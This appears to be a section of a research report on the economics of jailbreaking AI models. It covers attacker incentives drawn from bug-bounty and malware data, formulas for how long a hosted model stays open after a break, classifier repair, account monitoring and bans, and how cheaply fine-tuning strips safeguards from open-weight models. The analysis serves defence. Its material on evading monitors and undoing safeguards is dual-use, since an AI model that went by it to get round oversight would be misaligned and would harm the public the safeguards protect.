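Software companies have paid outsiders to find bugs for much longer than AI companies have paid for jailbreaks, and their records show which programmes attract bug hunters. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for many organisations. Organisations that had more web traffic or paid higher rewards received more bug reports each month. A programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many discoveries.

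Hunters also lose interest quickly. Discoveries peaked in the weeks after a programme's launch and then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, the tenth week brings about 40% as many discoveries as the first, and the 52nd brings about 20%. There were a few exceptions, including Twitter's programme, which received reports at a nearly constant rate.

Bug hunters have a financial incentive to move between programmes. Maillart and colleagues estimated the expected payoff of continuing to a given bug, which is the chance of getting that far multiplied by the total reward for doing so. The payoff at the tenth bug was about 65% lower than at the first within a single programme, but about 55% higher for someone who moved between programmes. In the simpler versions of the analysis, each new programme launched in a month also reduced the reports to every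 existing programme that month by a little over one.

Something similar probably happens with AI models. When a company releases a new model, many jailbreakers have good reason to leave the older ones, even if the public still uses them. A break on the first day therefore partly reflects a peak in attention. If nobody reports a break in a model's sixth month, people may have stopped trying.

These records count reports and don't measure the hunters' skill. A well-known organisation might receive more reports because it has more software to search, or because it attracts more beginners who find easy bugs. The 35 programmes also paid cash, whereas many jailbreakers attack models for free.

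The data do suggest, though, that ability may be much less evenly spread than a bell curve implies. The share of hunters who had found more than x bugs in a programme fell roughly in proportion to 1/x^1.63. Under that distribution, the top hunter in a crowd of 1,000 would typically find about 17 times as many bugs as the top hunter in a crowd of ten. Some of the inequality must come from differences in hours worked. There was also an upper limit on how many bugs one person found in any programme, and no hunter found most of them. A large and varied crowd is therefore valuable for more than its best member, as Brady and colleagues predicted in 1999.

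### Market share and malware

Researchers have long debated whether Macs had less malware than Windows PCs because they were more secure or because fewer people used them. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when criminals would start to target Macs. His model put the threshold at 16% of the market, according to Sparrowvsrevolution's Slashdot post *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware*, but mass attacks such as the Flashback trojan came when Macs had only 11%. O'Donnell explained that he had probably underestimated the antivirus software on Windows.

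In a simplified example, 84 out of 100 computers run Windows and 16 are Macs without antivirus software. If antivirus software stops 81% of attacks on the Windows machines, a criminal can infect about 16 computers of either kind. If it stops 88%, Macs become equally attractive at 11% of the market. A modest improvement in the popular system's defences can therefore push attackers towards the less popular one.

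Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, studied the same relationship from the platform's side. In his model, a platform's market share in equilibrium is the square root of the ratio of its competitor's vulnerability to its own. This presumably means the ratio between the two platforms' shares, since two equally vulnerable platforms can't each have the whole market. If so, a platform with three times as many users as its rival must be only a ninth as vulnerable to keep its lead. Arce concludes that market leaders have to keep increasing their spending on security.

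Malware authors attack other people's computers, so every additional user is another potential victim. Most jailbreakers, however, attack a model in order to use it themselves. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime gains nothing from the hundreds of millions of other people who use it. Market share matters to jailbreakers mainly because it brings publicity and a larger community with which to share methods. The comparison with malware works much better for prompt injection, where the victims are the model's other users.

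Attackers can also switch between AI models more easily than between operating systems. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, said that writing malware for a new system requires new skills and software, so attackers don't do it lightly. A jailbreaker can often paste the same prompt into another chatbot. One researcher's 2025 prompt worked unchanged on three of four leading models. If one model becomes harder to break, its attackers can move to an easier one within minutes.

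### Choosing the weakest model or the hardest

The best argument against the idea that prominent models draw the most dangerous attackers rests on this ease of switching. People who want harmful help would probably choose the weakest model that is good enough for the job, and the price gap that FAR.AI found between models gives them a strong reason to avoid the best-defended ones. Those who want recognition would probably choose the hardest model they have a chance of breaking, because an easy jailbreak earns little of it.

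The argument is less convincing for skilled criminals. Suppose a leading model would save a criminal 100 hours of work but takes an ordinary attacker 30 hours to jailbreak, while a weaker model would save 80 hours and takes one hour to jailbreak. An ordinary attacker saves 70 hours overall with the leading model and 79 with the weaker one, so the weaker one is the better choice. An attacker who jailbreaks models ten times as fast would save 97 hours with the leading model and just under 80 with the weaker one, so the leading model is the better choice.

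Strong safeguards can therefore raise the average skill of a model's attackers by driving less skilled people away, even if the model is not famous. The best-defended models also tend to be famous and unusually capable, so it is hard to tell which quality attracts a particular attacker. The evidence on spending has the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI put much more effort into protecting their recent models, but they said they did so because the models had become more dangerous, and they might have done the same for a model with few users.

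Capability matters most to a criminal who needs help that only the leading model can give, and who therefore has to break that model or give up. Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, and most of the jailbreaks they tested came from experienced red-teamers. A skilled attacker can therefore expect to get most of the benefit of a stronger model.

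AI companies' reports of misuse in 2025 and 2026 can't settle which models criminals choose, because each company mainly sees what happens on its own service. If a criminal uses a rival's weaker model or downloads an open-weight one, the developer of the leading model has no account to report. Skilled attackers may also be better at avoiding detection, in which case the reports would underrepresent them.

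The known cases fit more than one explanation. LiFO mentions people with little technical experience who have used AI tools for cyberattacks, automated extortion and malicious code. Misuse therefore doesn't require an expert, but the article doesn't link these people to particular models. If a group linked to China used the bypass for Claude Fable 5, as the US government reportedly suspected, then capable attackers did choose one of the best-defended models available.

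### Data that could settle the question

Collections of jailbreaks record where prompts appear but usually include little about the people who wrote them. In *PrompTrend* (2025), for example, 42.9% of jailbreaks first appeared on Discord, a chat platform. Attacks from Discord succeeded 3.9% of the time against Claude models and 1.6% against OpenAI's. *PrompTrend* suggests that Claude is more vulnerable to the psychological methods that develop on such platforms. Success rates alone can't rule out another explanation, which is that Discord's better attackers might have practised mostly on Claude.

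A contest could measure skill directly by having every entrant attack the same reference model for a fixed number of hours, then choose freely among several other models. If the people who did best on the reference model were more likely than the rest to choose famous models, prominence would be attracting skill as well as numbers. To separate the effect of fame from that of difficulty, the contest would need some famous models that are easy to break and some obscure ones that are hard. Anthropic asked applicants to its prototype bounty whether they were beginners, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters, which is a rough measure of experience. It could ask the same question in every bounty and publish each group's success rate.

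Developers could also report how many separate accounts repeatedly trigger their classifiers each week, and how many of those eventually get through. The first number would show whether attackers leave for a rival's new model, as bug hunters leave for new programmes. If the share that got through rose after a model became famous, while its safeguards stayed the same, that would suggest its attackers were becoming more skilled. The developer would first have to exclude accounts that had only copied a published jailbreak.

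## Deployment records: repair, monitoring and bans after a break

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards at any time after release. A replacement classifier applies to every user at once, so an attacker can lose a working jailbreak overnight. The harm the jailbreak does in the meantime depends partly on how quickly the developer learns of it and blocks it.

### From report to repair

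Reports of a break may come at any hour from bounty hunters, academics or the developer's own monitoring. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and OpenAI has a rapid-response programme that runs 24 hours a day.

Engineers first try to reproduce the jailbreak. Some reports fail at this point because the answer came from a different model, as Anthropic said of some of Pliny's screenshots, or because the attack worked once by luck. If the jailbreak is real, the developer grades its severity. Anthropic has its draft scale for this, and the Frontier Model Forum's framework uses similar criteria, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, lists as capability gains, scope and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy.

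The severity grade affects how fast the developer acts. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. These could be crude, such as blocking a whole subject for a few days while engineers work on a more precise fix.

The lasting repair is often a retrained classifier. Engineers have a language model write many variations on the reported prompts, then train the classifier to block both the originals and the variations. Before the new version goes live, they need to check that harmless requests still get through and that the retraining hasn't reopened an old weakness. The second check is called regression testing, and OpenAI does it with the jailbreaks from its earlier rounds of testing. Anthropic has also promised to share new safeguards with the US government so that officials can test them independently.

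### How long the system stays open

If a repair takes P days and attackers then need B days to find the next jailbreak, the system is vulnerable for P days of each cycle of P + B days, or P/(P + B) of the time. If B is five days and P is two, that is 2/7, or about 29%. Halving the repair time to one day reduces it to 1/6, or about 17%.

Doubling B to ten days would have exactly the same effect, because only the ratio of P to B matters. But it could take far more work, because even in Brady and colleagues' account of ordinary software, doubling B requires doubling the testing done so far. A developer that now takes two days to repair a jailbreak may find it much easier to cut that to one.

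The formula assumes that the developer learns of every break immediately. If attackers keep each jailbreak secret for D days, the system is open for (D + P)/(D + P + B) of the time.

| Days before the developer learns of the break (D) | Days to repair it (P) | Days until the next break (B) | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 81% |
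| 20 | 1 | 5 | 81% |

When a break stays secret for 20 days, halving the repair time makes almost no difference. A developer in that position should spend its money on learning of breaks sooner, through monitoring or rewards for people who report them.

The formula also assumes that breaks come one at a time, but attackers keep looking for new ones while engineers repair the last. If new jailbreaks turn up at random every five days on average, and engineers immediately start a two-day repair on each, at least one is open for 1 − e^(−2/5) of the time, or about 33%. If a small team has to repair them one after another, the figure is higher, and if each repair takes more than five days, the backlog keeps growing.

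"Open" here means open to someone who knows the jailbreak. If a bounty hunter reports the jailbreak privately and nobody else has found it, no harm may occur in the two days before the repair.

### Published repair times

Developers seldom publish how long repairs take, and the few available figures mostly concern faults in the software around a model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation got past ChatGPT agent's protections about half the time by combining ordinary software flaws in the product with an attack on the model itself. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day.

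The security company Aurascape (2025) says in a press release that on 4 August 2025 it reported a flaw in the same product, in the temporary workspace where the agent runs code. It says OpenAI confirmed the flaw that day and patched it within two weeks. The flaw could have let users bypass safeguards, but it was again partly an ordinary software fault, which a programmer can correct. Neither case is a good guide to how long it takes to block a jailbreak that consists only of words.

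Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked a jailbreak of that kind, and the company had it ready within 18 days of the government's order. If the next break always came five days after a repair, a developer that took 18 days to make each repair would be vulnerable 78% of the time, compared with 74% for two-week repairs and 17% for one-day repairs. The 18-day and two-week figures are upper limits on the repair time.

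Some weaknesses cannot be repaired quickly. According to CyberScoop, work with US and UK government testers uncovered a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it. Such a rebuild probably takes much longer than retraining one classifier, and the developer has to rely on monitoring and bans until it is finished.

### Whether repairs stop variants

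A repair that blocks only the reported prompt gives little protection, since an attacker can reword the prompt. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how far a defence can generalise from very few examples. They used six kinds of jailbreak against three models, including GPT-4o, each with a classifier that screened incoming requests. The defence was given one successful attack of each kind. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each attack, aimed at other harmful subjects, and the researchers retrained the classifier on them.

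New attacks of the same six kinds became more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and variants that the defence had never seen became more than 15 times less likely to succeed. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% when the researchers trained the classifier only on the original examples, and about 1.3% when they added the full set of imitations. A simpler defence, which looked for telltale patterns in the text, did well against the original kinds, but its effectiveness dropped much more than the classifier's against the variants.

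A 15-fold reduction is useful, but a persistent attacker can still succeed. If a variant's success rate falls from 60% to 4%, the attacker needs about 25 attempts on average instead of two, and a developer that watches for repeated blocks would probably notice them.

Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance, so the test doesn't show what happens when attackers study the repaired system and adjust. In later work, adaptive attacks beat the defences of this kind that Nasr and colleagues tested, and two such attacks beat both of the fixed defences in *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026).

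One response is to update the defence without waiting for a report. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposes a filter that updates itself whenever it receives a request unlike those it has seen before. This could shorten both D and P for attacks that look unusual, but a jailbreak that resembled ordinary conversation would trigger no update. Updating on new attacks might also make the filter worse at catching old ones, a problem that regression testing is meant to detect.

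### Monitoring and bans

Monitoring gives the developer a second chance to catch attackers who get past the live safeguards. OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 looks for patterns across a user's conversations that no single message would reveal. When an account reaches a set level of risk in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI may send it for closer automated review and sometimes human review. Depending on what the review finds, the company can watch the account more closely, block a wider range of its requests, withdraw access to the most sensitive abilities, or suspend or ban it. It may also invite the user to apply for a programme that gives verified professionals more freedom.

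Many people reach the model through another company's product, so banning that company's account could cut off thousands of innocent users. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one person. With Astra, OpenAI also made the model more cautious for accounts it rates as higher risk.

These measures work best against long projects. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If monitoring had a 5% chance of detecting each exchange, independently of the others, it would detect 99% of attackers who made 100 exchanges but only 5% of those who needed a single answer. The real figure for 100 exchanges is probably lower, because a jailbreak that hides one exchange from the monitor is likely to hide the next too.

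Monitoring also needs records. Anthropic requires customers who use Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it says allows it to research and mitigate jailbreaks. If someone reports a jailbreak on 30 June, the company can search that month's records for other people who used it, and ban them or study how they adapted it. Those records would not include anyone who used the jailbreak in April and then stopped, which limits how much the company can learn about a jailbreak that attackers kept secret for a long time.

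### The people monitoring misses

AI companies publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. These reports can show that monitoring sometimes catches people who got past the first layers, but not what share of them it catches. Suppose a company bans 90 accounts that had beaten its classifiers. Its report would be the same whether monitoring had caught 90% of 100 such accounts and missed ten, or caught 30% of 300 and missed 210.

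Undetected cases distort other figures. The average time from first misuse to ban looks short because the company can't include people it never banned. A rise in bans may mean that monitoring has improved or that there are more attackers.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's monitoring system on cases from real traffic, its own investigators and machine-written examples. Investigators can supply only cases they have found, so the test may be a poor measure of how well the system detects kinds of misuse that nobody has noticed. OpenAI also doesn't say how many accounts it has restricted or banned under these rules.

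A developer could estimate the share of offenders it misses by having red-teamers use working jailbreaks from ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring team. If the team caught 12 of the 40 testers, 90 bans would suggest about 300 offenders. The estimate would be rough, since hired testers may behave differently from criminals, but it would be better than a list of the offenders caught.

### What the defences cost

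Much of the disruption from safeguards falls on legitimate users. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that they also interfere with harmless work, and lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. For Astra, OpenAI warned that the extra checks might pause or stop tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially during long agent runs.

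Delays matter most to people defending a network during an attack. In *The safety penalty*, an article from Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) complains that increasingly restrictive models hamper incident response while attackers face no such limits. Cisco sells security products, so it isn't neutral, but the complaint is consistent with OpenAI's own warnings.

Each repair can cause a few more harmless requests to be blocked. At one repair every seven days, as in the example with P = 2 and B = 5, a developer makes about 52 a year. If each one wrongly blocked another 0.05% of requests, the year's repairs would block an extra 2.6%. However, Peng and colleagues' best method barely increased refusals, because they adjusted the classifier to keep the overall rate steady. But they measured refusals on ordinary chatbot conversations, and mistakes are probably harder to avoid in cybersecurity,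 where Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests.

Keeping records reduces users' privacy. Anthropic admits that its 30-day rule "carries real costs for us with customers", and a firm that handles confidential documents might well choose a model whose developer keeps no records. Monitoring that compares a user's conversations over time reduces privacy further, because the system has to store and read more of them.

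The computing demands of monitoring are becoming more manageable. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to select which conversations its slower monitor examines, much as Anthropic does with its two-stage classifiers. On high-risk subjects, users may also have to wait, because the system can pause a reply partway through to check it for harmful content. Continuous testing requires further computing, as OpenAI plans to keep running its automated search for jailbreaks as long as GPT-5.6 is in use.

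### Open-weight models

Repair, monitoring and bans don't work once someone has downloaded a model's parameters. The developer can release a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. In the formula, P becomes infinite after the first break, and the system stays open permanently.

The safeguards therefore have to be part of the model itself, and most safeguards of that kind are easy to remove. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, note that a few hundred steps of further training, at negligible cost, can undo a model's refusal training or restore knowledge that its developer tried to erase after it was trained.

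The most durable method so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about certain biological subjects and found that the resulting language models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, with no loss of general ability. That is many times better than earlier methods, but training of that length is still inexpensive. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run takes close to ten hours on a single high-end processor and costs about $50, if the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to use it.

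Maiwald's team, which included researchers from AISI, then tested the same safeguard on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering worked well at first. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

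Further training on the missing data then restored almost all of the lost performance. This took between $47 and $79 of computing for the largest model. At the same prices, it cost about $14 for a model with 650 million parameters and little more than a dollar for one with 150 million. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, but even a hundred times the largest model's cost would be less than $8,000, which many organisations could afford.

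These figures don't include finding and preparing the data, most of which is public for proteins but might not be in other fields. The team trained only one model of each kind. They also used fewer training steps than the original version of this model family, which probably made filtering look weaker than it would be after full training. But there may be cheaper ways to recover the lost ability than the one they tested. They also measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, not how much the models would help someone cause harm.

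Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that a model trained on filtered data may retain harmful knowledge, which common techniques can recover. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it. It adds that retraining a model has historically taken time and skill, and that the spread of capable coding agents could reduce both. Still, most developers in this field do not attempt filtering. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that only 1.4% of biological AI models other than language models have any safeguards, compared with 95% of leading language models.

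Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the sensitive data. Their results give some support to controlling the data, because the models needed examples from a particular family of viruses to do well on it and did not generalize easily from other families. Access would have to be restricted before the data became public, because a developer can't recall a dataset or a model after release.

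Repairs to a hosted model also matter less once open-weight models match its capabilities, and in cybersecurity this now happens sooner. In 2026, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.
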